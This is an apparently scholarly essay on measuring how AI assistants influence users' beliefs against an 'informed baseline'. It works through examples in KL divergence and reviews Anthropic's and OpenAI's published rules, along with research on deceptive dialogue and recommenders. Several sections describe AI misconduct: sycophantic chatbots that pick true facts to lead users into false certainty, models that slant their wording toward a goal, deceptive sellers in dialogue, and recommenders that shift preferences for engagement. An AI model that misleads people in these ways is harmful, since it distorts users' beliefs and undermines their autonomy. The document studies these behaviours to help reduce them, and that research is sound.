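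Narrowing the advisor's task to accuracy would exclude both kinds of case. The definition could read as follows:

> The informed baseline is the credence that the user, in semi-ideal conditions, would consider best supported by the information in front of her. Any reference to herself, her situation or the time refers to her actual self, her actual situation and the actual time when she asked.

On this version, the doctor's mistake doesn't matter and a lie doesn't change the baseline, because the informed user judges the medicines by all the evidence rather than by what her actual self was told. The patient's baseline is what she would conclude from the surgical evidence, even if a higher number would comfort her. Her credence that she has seen all the evidence should be close to 0. This version is in effect the exemplar with its references fixed, which suggests that, for beliefs, the advisor's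 wider concern for the person's good causes more trouble than it prevents. That concern still matters for choices, where the definition of manipulation uses it.

The narrower version also gives a reason to put the baseline first in Kullback–Leibler divergence. Suppose the informed patient's credence is 0.9. She would expect a credence of 0.5 to get an average logarithmic score of 0.693, where lower is better, and a credence of 0.9 to get 0.325. The difference, 0.368, is D(0.9 ‖ 0.5). More generally, D(q ‖ p) measures how much less accurate the informed user expects her actual credence p to be than her informed credence q. It is smallest when the two are equal, so for any question whose answer doesn't depend on what she believes, an informed self who cared only about accuracy would recommend her own credence.

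Surgery may be an exception, because a patient's confidence might affect the result. Suppose her chance of success is 0.8 plus a tenth of her credence in success. If her credence is 0.99, the chance is 0.899, so she is still overconfident. Her credence equals the chance it produces only at about 0.89. When a belief affects its own truth, the baseline has to be a credence that matches the chance it produces, and some questions may have more than one.

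### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their assistants

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish rules for how their assistants should influence people. Some of these rules depend on what a better-informed person would accept, but neither company's rules use that person's beliefs as a general baseline.

Anthropic published its current rules, *Claude's Constitution*, in January 2026. In them, Askell and Carlsmith define deception as attempting to create false beliefs that a person hasn't consented to and "wouldn't consent to if they understood what was happening". This definition depends on both whether the beliefs are false and what a better-informed person would consent to. But that person learns only what the assistant is doing to her, while Tarsney's informed person learns about the subject of the conversation. The word "attempting" also makes deception depend on intention, which Tarsney wanted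 to avoid.

The consent condition alone would allow useful falsehoods. If the patient would have agreed to an illusion about her operation, the assistant that created it would not have deceived her by this definition. Under other rules, however, the assistant should sincerely assert only what it believes to be true, and it shouldn't tell even the white lies that many people consider harmless. It may still let someone with a difficult diagnosis avoid hearing her chances if she doesn't want to know them.

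Askell and Carlsmith define manipulation by its method, as influence through "illegitimate means that bypass their rational agency". They add that the assistant should be suspicious of any influence it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, or that it expects would upset the person if she learned of it. This test again concerns her reaction to the influence. It would catch a hidden sales pitch but might miss an open argument that left out half the evidence. A separate rule against selective emphasis would cover that case.

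Their rule on dependence is closer to Tarsney's standard. Acceptable reliance on the assistant is the kind a person "would endorse on reflection". Someone who wants a piece of code may be happy never to learn how to write it, but someone who has said she wants to improve her programming may not be. The test applies to habits of use rather than particular beliefs. The document's broader aim, that people should see "more wisely and truly by their own lights", resembles the idea of an informed baseline but offers no way to measure one.

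OpenAI's rules have moved away from discouraging all influence. Its first Model Spec, published in 2024, listed "Don't try to change anyone's mind" among the default behaviors. Taken literally, that resembles a penalty on all change. In the February 2025 version, described in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI asked its models to avoid "steering users with an agenda" and to help users make their own best decisions. In the October 2025 version, *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI also said that it would not allow anyone to use its models for manipulation or to undermine human autonomy.

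The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from October 29, 2026, when the company reorganized its rules around five values, according to its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Two of these values bear on how a model influences users. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the value of honesty and transparency requires a model to tell the truth about its knowledge, actions and uncertainty, and that the value of human agency requires it to make people better able to understand things, decide and act on their own.

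*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage from the new Model Spec that comes very close to semi-ideal conditions. The model should consider how the user might respond to relevant information, to consequences she has overlooked, or to "an opportunity to think more deliberately". In OpenAI's example, a user about to send an angry email might regret it on reflection, and the model can raise that possibility. But it shouldn't treat its prediction of what she would eventually decide as a decision she has already made. OpenAI warns that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants risks paternalism.

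The passage is about decisions and when the model should raise a consideration, whereas an influence penalty would use the predicted result to score what the model did. The two are compatible if the assistant moves a user toward her informed beliefs by giving her the information and letting her respond, but they conflict if it predicts those beliefs and moves her to them by whatever means works best. A baseline defined only by the user's final beliefs permits both methods, so a developer who wanted to follow OpenAI's rule would need a separate restriction on methods.

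Published rules are also an imperfect guide to how the assistants behave. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Askell and Carlsmith write that Claude's behavior might not always match the constitution's ideals, although the document plays a crucial role in its training.

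## How the penalty would score an assistant's statements

Suppose a developer knows the informed baseline exactly, and a user asks an assistant whether a dietary supplement would help her. Her credence that it would is 0.5. The only evidence comes from two trials. The first trial's result was four times as likely if the supplement helps as if it doesn't. The second trial's result was eight times as likely if the supplement doesn't help as if it does.

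We find her credence after she learns a result by multiplying her odds by the strength of the evidence. She starts at odds of 1 to 1. The favorable trial alone raises her odds to 4 to 1, a credence of 0.8, and the unfavorable trial alone lowers them to 1 to 8, a credence of 0.11. Together, the trials give odds of 4 to 8, a credence of 1/3, which is her informed baseline. This assumes that the trials are independent, that she gives each its proper weight, and that the order she hears about them in makes no difference, which may not hold for real people.

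| What the assistant tells her | Her credence | Penalty on change | Divergence from informed baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0 | 0.057 |
| Only the favorable trial | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.511 |
| Only the unfavorable trial | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.174 |
| Both trials | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0 |

The penalty on change is the absolute difference from her starting credence. The last column is the Kullback–Leibler divergence D(q ‖ p), where q is the informed baseline.

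Silence scores best under the penalty on change, whereas telling her about both trials scores best under the informed baseline, as it should. But mentioning either trial alone scores worse than silence under the informed baseline, even though either statement would be true and relevant. Mentioning only the unfavorable trial moves her belief in the right direction, but too far.

The omitted trial causes this. If she hears only about the favorable trial, her odds are too high by a factor of eight, and if she hears only about the unfavorable one, they are too low by a factor of four. If the assistant says nothing, she misses both trials, which partly cancel, so her odds are too high by only a factor of two. If both trials had favored the supplement, her baseline would be about 0.97, and hearing about the 4-to-1 trial alone would cut the divergence from 0.557 with silence to 0.129. Partial disclosure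 is worse than silence only when the omitted evidence is strong enough and points the other way.

The user also has to assume that what she hears is a fair sample. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes the same error in a perfectly rational reasoner, who treats examples a chatbot picked to fit her hypothesis as if they came from the world at large. If the user suspected that the assistant was holding something back, her belief might not rise all the way to 0.8.

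An assistant can score 0 and still be dishonest. It could invent a trial that counted 2 to 1 against the supplement, and she would again end up at 1/3.

### Scoring sentences or whole conversations

An assistant usually can't convey two trials at the same instant. If it describes them in separate sentences, the developer has to decide when to measure the user's beliefs. The choice can reverse the ranking:

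| Scoring rule | Two turns of silence | Favorable trial, then unfavorable | Unfavorable trial, then favorable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add up the divergence after each sentence | 0.113 | 0.511 | 0.174 |
| Charge each sentence for movement away only | 0 | 0.454 | 0.118 |
| Charge for movement away, credit movement back | 0 | −0.057 | −0.057 |
| Measure the divergence once, at the end | 0.057 | 0 | 0 |

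Under the top two rules, an assistant scores better by saying nothing than by telling the user everything. The third rule avoids this because its penalties and credits add up to the final divergence minus the starting divergence. The starting divergence is the same whatever the assistant says, so the third rule ranks conversations exactly as a single measurement at the end does.

A developer could also wait until the end and penalize only movement away from the beliefs the user would hold if fully informed. Silence and full disclosure would then both receive a penalty of 0, so any incentive to choose one over the other would have to come from the task reward.

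Scoring whole conversations has a drawback too. The user might order the supplement while her credence is 0.8 and never read the next message. An assistant could mislead her for an hour and correct everything in its last sentence. One compromise is to measure her beliefs at the end of each reply, because she can act on them then, and to expect each reply to include the important evidence on both sides.

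True statements can still lead a user to a false belief over many replies. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated a user who discusses a yes-or-no question with a chatbot for 100 rounds. In each round she states an opinion, and the chatbot sees two pieces of data and mentions one. Each piece points toward the true answer with probability 3/5. When the chatbot is sycophantic, it picks whichever true piece best supports the opinion she just stated.

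The researchers ran 10,000 conversations at each level of sycophancy and counted how often the user became at least 99% confident in the false answer. Users did so significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot, even when the chatbot was sycophantic in only a tenth of its replies. Users who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic were less vulnerable, but they still did worse than with an impartial chatbot once a fifth of its replies were sycophantic. A fact-checker would find no errors in any of these replies, but the penalty would be 4.5 for a user who is 99% confident in the false answer and would have been 99% confident in the true one after seeing all the data.

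### Wording, and listeners who correct for it

Current models may mislead more through the order and wording of facts than by leaving facts out. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) tested 12 language model configurations by having each summarize the same evidence twice, once neutrally and once on behalf of an institution with a goal, such as a university that wants more students. Each of the 160 scenarios had three favorable facts and three adverse ones. The goal hardly affected which facts the models included. The largest average shift was 0.03, on a scale where dropping one adverse fact counts as 0.33. But favorable facts tended to come earlier, and every model's wording shifted toward the goal, by 0.15 to 0.30 on a scale from −1 to 1. For example, a model might describe a maximum cost of $8,900 as "just $8,900".

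Giannouris and colleagues compared each summary with the same model's neutral summary rather than with anyone's beliefs, so their results don't measure how far such wording moves readers. In the supplement example, if the assistant described both trials but played down the unfavorable one, the user might treat it as counting 2 to 1 against the supplement instead of 8 to 1. She would then end up at 2/3. The penalty would be 0.231, about four times the penalty for silence, even though the answer would get full marks on a checklist of facts.

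Readers may also learn to expect slanted wording and allow for it. Bertomeu and Cheynel (2026), in *Truth and Deception*, study this possibility in an economic model. A speaker wants a listener to believe that some quantity, such as the value of a company, is high. The speaker pays a lying cost for departing from the literal meaning of the language, which is itself imprecise, and a deception cost of

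(e/2) × (listener's belief − speaker's own expectation)²

where e sets the size of the cost. The speaker's expectation is what the listener would also expect if she had the speaker's information, so the deception cost is in effect an influence penalty with an informed baseline.

Raising the deception cost makes the speaker's reports more informative but also more exaggerated. A listener who knows that reports run 10% high will subtract 10%, so the exaggeration deceives nobody and incurs no deception cost. Only the lying cost discourages it. If the lying cost is zero, reports can't fully reveal what the speaker knows. The most efficient policies that come close to full revelation have a high deception cost and some tolerance for lying.

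This suggests that a developer should combine an informed baseline with a separate, even if mild, penalty for false statements. But the model assumes that listeners know how much the speaker tends to exaggerate. A first-time user of an assistant doesn't know this, so exaggeration could mislead her even if it no longer misleads experienced users.

### When the baseline is uncertain

So far the developer has known the baseline. Suppose instead that it could be q₁, q₂ and so on, with probabilities w₁, w₂ and so on, and let q̄ be the average of these possible baselines, weighted by their probabilities. If the user ends up with credence p, the expected penalty is

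Σ wᵢ D(qᵢ ‖ p) = C − q̄ ln p − (1 − q̄) ln(1 − p)

where C collects the terms that don't depend on p. The slope of this expression with respect to p is

(p − q̄) / (p(1 − p))

The expected penalty decreases as the user's credence p rises toward q̄, the average of the possible baselines, and increases as p rises above q̄. It is therefore smallest when p equals q̄.

Reversing the divergence changes the best credence to the one whose odds are the geometric mean of the baselines' odds, because the slope of Σ wᵢ D(p ‖ qᵢ) is the logarithm of the user's odds minus the average logarithm of the baselines' odds. *Geometric and Arithmetic Likelihood Aggregation for Diffusions with Heterogeneous Volatility* (2026) states both results in a general form that also covers questions with more than two answers.

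Suppose the baseline is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.5. With the baseline first in the divergence, the best credence is the average, 0.70. With the order reversed, the best credence is 0.75, because the odds are 9 to 1 and 1 to 1 and their geometric mean is 3 to 1. The gap widens when one possible baseline is close to certainty. For 0.999 and 0.5, the best credence is 0.75 with the baseline first and 0.97 with the order reversed. In the reversed order, a possible baseline of exactly 1, however unlikely, would make the best credence 1, which is another reason to put the baseline first.

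The best credence can differ under other measures of distance. *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017), on combining the opinions of several experts, pairs squared distance with the ordinary average. With absolute difference, the best credence is the median, which can jump after a small change in the probabilities. If the baseline is 0.9 with probability 0.51 and 0.5 otherwise, the best credence is 0.9, but if that probability falls to 0.49, it drops to 0.5.

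An average can also be a credence that the user would never hold on reflection. Suppose the assistant knows all the evidence but doesn't know whether she would settle on 0.9 or 0.5 after considering it. If the assistant talks her into the average, 0.70, her credence differs from the one she would reach on reflection in either case, and the expected penalty is 0.102. If it shows her the evidence instead and she thinks it through, she reaches her own baseline, and the penalty is 0. So when the assistant is uncertain how she would respond to the evidence, the expected penalty is lower for showing it to her than for steering her to a number.

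This doesn't work when the evidence is missing. If the assistant has heard that an unpublished trial exists but can't find out what it showed, it has nothing to show her, and an intermediate credence may be the best available. The result also takes the probabilities as given. An assistant that supplied them might skew them to lower its own penalty.

### Training against distance from the truth

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, trained a model on a measure of this kind, with the truth as the baseline. They used four dialogue tasks. In one, a seller tries to persuade a buyer to visit a house, and each of five statements about the house, such as that it has a garage, is either true or false. The others involve nutrition advice, an appeal for a charity, and bargaining over books, hats and balls. Language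 models played both the speaker and the listener, and a language model reported the listener's beliefs after each of the speaker's turns.

The researchers' main measure, "belief misalignment", is the listener's distance from the truth at the end minus her distance at the start, divided by the number of turns the speaker took. Movement toward the truth lowers the score, so the order of the speaker's statements doesn't matter if the listener ends up with the same beliefs. The researchers compared this measure with one of how much her beliefs changed in any direction, and with three based on judging the speaker's statements one by one.

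Twenty annotators rated how deceptive the speaker was in 60 of the dialogues. Distance from the truth correlated most strongly with their ratings (0.788), followed by sheer belief change (0.738). Correlations for the measures based on individual statements ranged from 0.584 to 0.672. With only 60 dialogues, the 95% confidence interval for the top correlation is roughly 0.67 to 0.87, so its lead over belief change could be due to chance.

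The difference between the two measures is clearer in individual dialogues. In one, the buyer at first assumed that the house had all five features, and the seller truthfully told her that it had no garage or basement. Her distance from the truth fell to zero, but the seller scored 2 on the measure of belief change, on a task where scores generally ran from 0 to 2.5. The same problem would arise with real users. *Just the Facts* (2026) reports that conversations with an AI system weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories by supplying counterevidence. Belief fell by 10.7 points even among people with low trust in AI. A penalty on all belief change would discourage these conversations.

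Abdulhai and colleagues then used reinforcement learning on the house task to train a small Llama model to reduce misalignment. The trained model's misalignment score was 0.11, compared with 0.49 for the standard instruction-tuned version, and its task reward was 0.40, compared with 0.53. Some loss of reward is expected, because a seller who stops misleading buyers will persuade fewer of them to visit. But fine-tuning on filtered dialogues, a simpler method, reduced misalignment to 0.25 and kept task reward at 0.52, so the strongest penalty may not give the best trade-off.

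The experiment shows that developers can train a model on where a listener's beliefs end up, rather than on whether each sentence is true. It offers less evidence about an informed baseline, because each fact had a known answer. The researchers deliberately kept the facts unrelated, because otherwise a true statement could mislead. For example, a buyer who hears that a house has many bathrooms might wrongly infer that it has many bedrooms. When the facts are unrelated, each true statement moves a listener who trusts the speaker closer to the truth. The supplement example differs because both trials bear on the same question.

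Using the truth as the baseline would also give the wrong incentive in that example. Suppose the supplement helps. The logarithmic score (lower is better) is then 0.223 if the user hears only about the favorable trial and 1.099 if she hears about both. A developer who knew that the supplement works and trained on this score would teach the assistant to hide the unfavorable trial, which is the kind of paternalism Tarsney warns about. Under the informed baseline, telling her about both trials scores better whether or not the supplement works.

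Another limitation is that the listener was a language model. Shen and colleagues found that language models' predictions of how far a conversation would shift people's beliefs correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.5 with the actual shifts, and were systematically miscalibrated. People may also be worse than the simulated buyer at telling good arguments from bad ones. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found no evidence that assistants were more persuasive when they argued for true answers than for false ones. After the last conversation, participants were much more confident than at the start, but their accuracy had gone from 50% to 47%.

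Tone also matters. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* reports an experiment with 304 people in which detailed answers in a moderately confident tone were associated with the largest changes in belief. If a simulated listener responds to tone differently than people do, a model trained against it might score well and still leave people further from the baseline.

### Experiments closer to an informed standard

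Some researchers have used standards that depend on what people think once they know more. *RLHS* (2025) replaces users' immediate feedback on an assistant with feedback given in hindsight. In one example, a shopper wants the cheapest television that can play 3D films. A model trained on immediate feedback falsely said that the cheapest of three sets could do so. A model trained on partial hindsight said that this set's 3D capability wasn't specified and recommended the cheapest set known to have it. However, the informed judgment here is a rating of the assistant's help rather than a credence, so a user could be glad of a purchase and still believe something false about it.

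*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) comes closer to measuring an informed belief. Participants rated their position on a policy from 1 to 7, reflected on it individually, rated it again, and then discussed it in a group. An AI system guided some participants' reflection by asking questions and suggesting searches, and these participants were more likely than the others to report looking up outside information. One of them supported work requirements for Medicaid, the American health program for people on low incomes, but realized that this support was based on "abstract arguments" and that they didn't know how the policy would work in practice.

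A developer could treat the rating after reflection as a rough informed baseline, but the researchers used it to study how far opinions moved, not to score an assistant. The AI system that guided the reflection might also have influenced people's final ratings, so the baseline would partly reflect that system's choice of questions.

To test the proposal directly, Tarsney suggests measuring people's beliefs before and after they see an AI system's output, and again under the closest approximation of semi-ideal conditions researchers can manage. Developers could then train the system on the differences. He considers this unrealistic at scale because evaluating even one model would take thousands of hours of work.

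## Can anyone reach or measure the fully informed state?

The worked examples assumed that the developer knew the informed baseline. In practice someone has to find it, and they might fail for any of three reasons. It may be impossible for a person to be fully informed. It may be possible, but nobody could observe what she would then believe. Or researchers might be able to bring people close enough to that state and ask them what they believe, but at a cost no developer would pay.

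### Lives that a person can know only from inside

The best-known argument that nobody could be fully informed comes from Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, who called the full-information approach to a person's good unworkable. His argument concerns someone comparing the whole lives open to her, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. A fully informed person knows accurately what each of those lives would be like.
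2. She can know what some lives are like only by living them.
3. If she lives them in turn and remembers them all, the earlier lives change how the later ones feel.
4. If she forgets each life before starting the next, she must recover the memories at the end to compare them, and remembering a life is different from living it.
5. Either way, she doesn't know accurately what each life would be like.

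Sobel later used first kisses to illustrate the problem with accumulating experience. Someone who has kissed many people can't find out what a different first kiss would have been like, because she can no longer experience a kiss as someone who has never kissed anyone.

Forgetting each life avoids that problem but creates others, which crazy88 and a co-author describe. Suppose a woman spent one of the lives in a convent. When her memories return, she also remembers dozens of secular lives, and her outlook may have changed too much for her to judge the convent fairly. Sobel also thought the process might drive her insane. Requiring that she stay sane may not help, because any version of her similar enough to speak for her might break down.

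Two more of Sobel's objections concern the advice such a person would give. Her informed selves at different ages might disagree. And an advisor used to perfection might decide that her limited actual self would be better off dead, just as a healthy person might think she would be better off dead than living with severe brain damage.

Connie Rosati's 1995 argument concerns character rather than memory. Norlin (1995), in a review that shares the title of Rosati's article, *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, illustrates it by comparing a choice of ice cream with a choice of life. Choosing licorice over peach doesn't change a person's tastes. But someone choosing between a life of sympathy for others and a life of obtuseness is choosing which sensibilities to develop, and she needs the right sensibilities to appreciate either life fully. A fully informed advisor,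 able to appreciate both, would have to change so completely between them that she would have no personality of her own left to prefer one.

Norlin doubts that this proves such an advisor impossible. He thinks Rosati shows only that trying to imagine one leads to vexing problems. *Against utilitarianism*, which the writer gwern posted on LessWrong, summarizes the debate and reports Anton Tupa's argument that an informed person could judge a life from facts about it, without taking up its point of view. Gwern also objects there that Sobel's argument requires a judge who never makes mistakes, which no way of judging lives could provide. Rosati has a related complaint, that a self built from a person's current motives can't address what kind of person she should be. Beaulieu replies in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* that those motives include her ideals.

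Crazy88 and a co-author suggest simulating several versions of a person, each developed along a different path, and letting them vote and trade, so that no one mind has to hold every life. The result could be wrong because no version would have lived all the lives, but some error is acceptable in an estimate, though not in a definition. Sobel wrote in 2009 that informed-desire accounts were still the most plausible, despite the objections he and others had raised.

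### How much survives for one factual question

An informed baseline for a factual question requires much less. To judge whether two medicines are safe together, a user needs the leaflet, the trial reports and some help understanding them. She doesn't need to know what any life is like from the inside. Reading one report might affect how she interprets the next, but she can still understand it. Researchers can also vary the order in which different people read the reports and measure how much difference it makes.

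Rosati's worry still applies in a weaker form. Following the evidence without help might take years of training, and a user who trained as a pharmacist might come to care about different things. That change hardly matters for the question about the medicines, because their safety doesn't depend on her character. It matters more for the woman deciding whether to move her father into a care home. Perhaps no description can fully convey what living there would be like for him. If she worked in such a home for five years to find out, her views about what children owe their parents might change.

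Some personal questions depend less on experience than they seem to. If 15 in 100 similar patients regretted an operation, a patient can sensibly hold a credence of 0.15 that she would too, without having lived through their recoveries or felt the regret herself. She can't learn from this figure how bad the regret would be, so Sobel's objection still applies to her choice, though not to this credence.

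Baker, in *Deliberators Must Be Imperfect*, gives a different argument against omniscience. An omniscient person would already know what she was going to do, so she couldn't rationally deliberate about it. Baker leaves open whether this undermines theories of a person's good. A similar puzzle would arise for beliefs if the user's information included the credence she was about to reach. Semi-ideal conditions avoid this puzzle because no public record contains that credence.

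Norlin also distinguishes knowing everything about one's options from knowing all that one is capable of knowing, and thinks Rosati might accept a theory based on the second. Rosati refers to "ordinary optimal conditions", in which a person is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information. This standard is close to Tarsney's, and people can sometimes meet it.

Nobody can apply the fully informed standard literally to a question with a large literature. If 2,000 public documents bear on the safety of a drug and each takes 15 minutes to read, one person would need 500 hours to read them all. Researchers will have to give a participant a selection or a summary, so they will measure only the participant's response to that material.

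### A random feed in place of an omniscient user

A developer cannot use the fully informed state if they have never observed anyone in it, even if someone could reach it in principle. For this reason, Carroll and colleagues, in their 2022 work on recommender systems, replaced their "omniscient" user with one who sees random items. This at least prevents the recommender from shaping the user's idea of what content exists.

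Tests of the idea used simulated users, because nobody can observe real users' preferences directly to check the results. The simulated users shifted their tastes partly toward those they expected future feeds to satisfy. Users with certain tastes also chose more predictably, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving users toward those tastes, and a recommender trained only for long-term engagement did so.

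The penalized recommender's training gave equal weight to three scores: engagement, how much users would have valued the same content if they had kept their initial preferences, and how much they would have valued it with the preferences a random feed would have produced.

| Score | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Value under initial preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 |
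| Value under random-feed preferences | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Combined score | 6.33 | 16.05 |

The combined score rose sharply, as expected, because the penalized recommender was trained on that same combination. The table shows that the recommender could stay close to both reference points by giving up about 30% of its engagement.

A developer working with real users would also have to estimate their preferences. Carroll and colleagues therefore repeated the test with a model of users fitted to records of past choices. The unpenalized recommender trained on this model had a true combined score of 3.36, but the model's estimate was 7.17. For the penalized recommender, the true score was 15.52 and the estimate was 15.15. The model ranked the two correctly, but its estimate for the unpenalized recommender, which had shifted people's preferences more, was over twice the true score.

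A user of a random feed doesn't much resemble an informed one. Suppose one item in 10,000 on a platform explains that two medicines are dangerous together. A user who sees 1,000 random items has about a one-in-ten chance of seeing it. She gets a representative sample of the platform, including its rumors and advertisements. In the simulation, the random feed also moved users' tastes, in the opposite direction from the engagement-driven recommender. Carroll and colleagues say one can think of the random feed as approximating no recommender at all, which makes it a version of the do-nothing baseline.

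For an assistant, the nearest equivalent might be a random sample of web pages about the user's question. The pages would be relevant, but a false claim copied across a thousand sites would count for more than a careful trial published in one journal.

### What it would cost to ask people

Tarsney would measure people's beliefs before a conversation with the AI system, after it, and again once they have studied the evidence. Suppose a person's credence is 0.5 before the conversation, 0.8 after it, and 0.6 once she has studied the evidence. The conversation moved her from 0.1 away from her informed belief to 0.2 away.

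To judge a whole system, researchers would have to repeat this with many people, questions and choices, and companies can cheaply produce many variants of a model. Tarsney's estimate of thousands of work-hours per model is plausible. With 100 questions, 50 people per question and two hours of study each, the third measurement alone would take 10,000 hours.

However, the third measurement doesn't have to involve the AI system. What people believe after studying the evidence for two hours doesn't depend on which assistant a developer wants to test, so researchers could measure it once and reuse the result until the evidence changed. This would also avoid a problem with measuring the same people three times, since the conversation may affect how they read the evidence afterwards.

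Reused results come from other people, so they provide only a group average, not the user's own baseline. Suppose everyone starts with a credence of 0.5, and on reflection half would settle on 0.9 and half on 0.1. The average informed credence is 0.5, so an assistant that leaves everyone where they started appears perfect. The penalty measured against each person's own baseline would be 0.368 for everyone.

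Training needs far more measurements than testing, because the developer must score a very large number of conversations. Tarsney therefore expects AI systems to do most of the scoring, after being trained on a smaller set of careful human judgments.

### Deliberative polls

Deliberative polls come closest to Tarsney's third measurement. The political scientist James Fishkin developed them at Stanford in the 1980s to find out what the public would think about an issue if it had the time and resources to consider it. Organizers poll a random, representative sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, have them discuss the issue in small groups, and let them question experts with opposing views. Organizers then poll them again.

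*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) used four of these polls as a standard for judging chatbots. The polls were held in the United States between 2019 and 2023, with 393 to 962 participants each. They covered 65 proposals on taxes and benefits, climate and energy, voting, and chatbots. The researchers recruited 4,088 other Americans to each talk to one of six language models. About three quarters discussed one of the polls' topics, and the rest discussed travel as a control.

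Conversations about the topics moved individual ratings by an average of 0.94 points on a 0–10 scale for general political proposals and 1.30 for proposals about chatbots. Across proposals, average opinion tended to move in the same direction as it had in the polls. The researchers found no such pattern among people who had discussed travel, so thinking about the proposals twice or using a chatbot doesn't seem to explain it.

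The deliberative polls brought people's opinions closer together and narrowed the average gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points. After the chatbot conversations, opinions were slightly more spread out, though not significantly more than in the control group, and the gap between the parties didn't change significantly. An assistant can therefore match the average shift in opinion from a deliberative poll without bringing individuals to the views they would have reached by deliberating. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the chatbots may have told people what they wanted to hear, but they didn't test this.

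Reusing old polls reduced the work needed for the comparison. The conversations about the topics lasted ten minutes on average, or about 85 hours in total per model. That total excludes the questionnaires and the time spent on the original polls, but it suggests that testing another model against an existing baseline could take far fewer resources than Tarsney feared.

Using a poll as an informed baseline assumes that the briefings covered what mattered, that the discussion helped people think rather than pressing them to agree, and that the results are still current. Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration, among other issues, because the relevant information had changed within a few years. The polls also measured support for policies, which depends on values as well as facts, so the ratings aren't credences. Hewitt and colleagues don't recommend their benchmark as a training target.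 A chatbot could produce the same shifts in opinion as the polls by different means, and it could influence people for the better while moving them in a different direction from the polls.

### Informed voters and informed shoppers

Researchers can also estimate informed opinion without informing anybody, by looking at people who already know more. Larry Bartels did this for the six American presidential elections from 1972 to 1992 in *Uninformed votes* (1996). He used survey data to measure how votes varied with political knowledge among people of similar social and demographic backgrounds, then predicted how each voter would have voted if fully informed. Interviewers rated each person's knowledge on a five-point scale, according to *bartels 1996 uninformed votes* (2007), a set of notes on the study.

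Bartels tested two reasons why voters' ignorance might not matter. The first was that voters can get by on simple cues. *How smart is the American voter?* discusses President Gerald Ford, who tried to eat a tamale without removing the husk. The political scientist Samuel Popkin thought that familiarity with a group's food was an easy test of whether a politician could relate to its concerns. Bartels replied that neither he nor Popkin knew whether the test was reliable. The second reason was that individual errors might cancel out across millions of voters.

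The results contradicted both. Bartels found that people's actual probabilities of voting for a candidate differed from their estimated informed probabilities by about ten percentage points on average. Many of these differences canceled out, but not all. Incumbent presidents did almost five points better than they would have with a fully informed electorate, and Democratic candidates did almost two points better.

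These estimates assume that a voter who learned more would vote like well-informed people who share her characteristics in the survey. But people who follow politics closely may differ from otherwise similar people in ways that a survey doesn't record, such as how strongly they identify with a party, and some of those differences may be why they follow politics. "Fully informed" here also means only that an interviewer gave someone the top rating, which is a much lower standard than having studied the evidence on each issue.

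*Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?* (Bronnenberg, Dubé and colleagues, 2015) applied similar reasoning to shopping, combining records of American households' purchases with surveys of shoppers' occupations and knowledge. When buying headache remedies, the average shopper chose a national brand over a store brand 26% of the time, while pharmacists did so 9% of the time. For pantry staples such as salt and sugar, the share of spending that went to national brands was 12 percentage points lower among chefs than among similar shoppers who weren't chefs.

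This is good evidence about what informed people do, because pharmacists have the relevant knowledge and are spending their own money. To treat their choices as what everyone would choose if informed, a developer has to assume that pharmacists choose differently from other people because of their knowledge, rather than their income, habits or whatever led them to become pharmacists. That seems reasonable for headache pills, since a store brand usually contains the same active ingredient. It would be less reasonable for a choice between a painful treatment and a shorter life, where a pharmacist's knowledge would help but her priorities might differ from the patient's.

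### Results that only an AI system has

All these measurements rely on information that people already have. Tarsney likewise limits the baseline to information available to humanity as a whole, which causes a problem if an AI system has discovered something unpublished. Suppose a developer's system analyzes hospital records and finds signs that two medicines are dangerous together. The public evidence would lead the user to a credence of 0.95 that the combination is safe, and the new analysis would lower it to 0.30. She starts at 0.95 and would believe a warning.

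| Evidence behind the baseline | Penalty for silence | Penalty for the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Public evidence only | 0 | 0.96 |
| Public evidence and the new analysis | 1.50 | 0 |

The penalty is the divergence D(q ‖ p), where q is the baseline. Under the public-evidence rule, the assistant gets the lowest penalty by keeping a dangerous discovery to itself. The developer could instead include the system's conclusions in the baseline, but the penalty would then push users toward those conclusions even if they were wrong, and nobody outside the company could tell.

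A better rule would count the evidence behind a result if the people whose judgments set the baseline can examine it. A mathematical proof would usually qualify, because other mathematicians can check it. The hospital analysis would qualify if the developer showed the people setting the baseline the data or, if privacy rules prevented that, a report from an independent statistician who had checked it. The developer would also have to hand over all the relevant evidence it held. Otherwise a company with one favorable and one unfavorable analysis could submit only the favorable one, and the baseline would reward the assistant for leaving out the other.

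The baseline would still change as new evidence appeared. Don Loeb objected to full-information theories on the grounds that limiting the information to the science of a person's day would make what is good for her depend implausibly on the date. That dependence is appropriate for an influence penalty, because an assistant shouldn't incur a penalty for failing to mention a trial that nobody has run. But researchers would have to keep the measurements up to date. If they measured the baseline in January and a journal published an important trial in May, an assistant that told users about the trial in June would incur a penalty for being better informed than the baseline.

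## Does full information lead to one set of beliefs?

When researchers give a person the evidence and then ask what she believes, they learn what she concluded on that occasion. She might have reached a different conclusion if she had read the documents in a different order, or watched a film instead of studying a table. Either conclusion could count as her informed belief, and a developer who needs one number for the penalty would have to choose between them.

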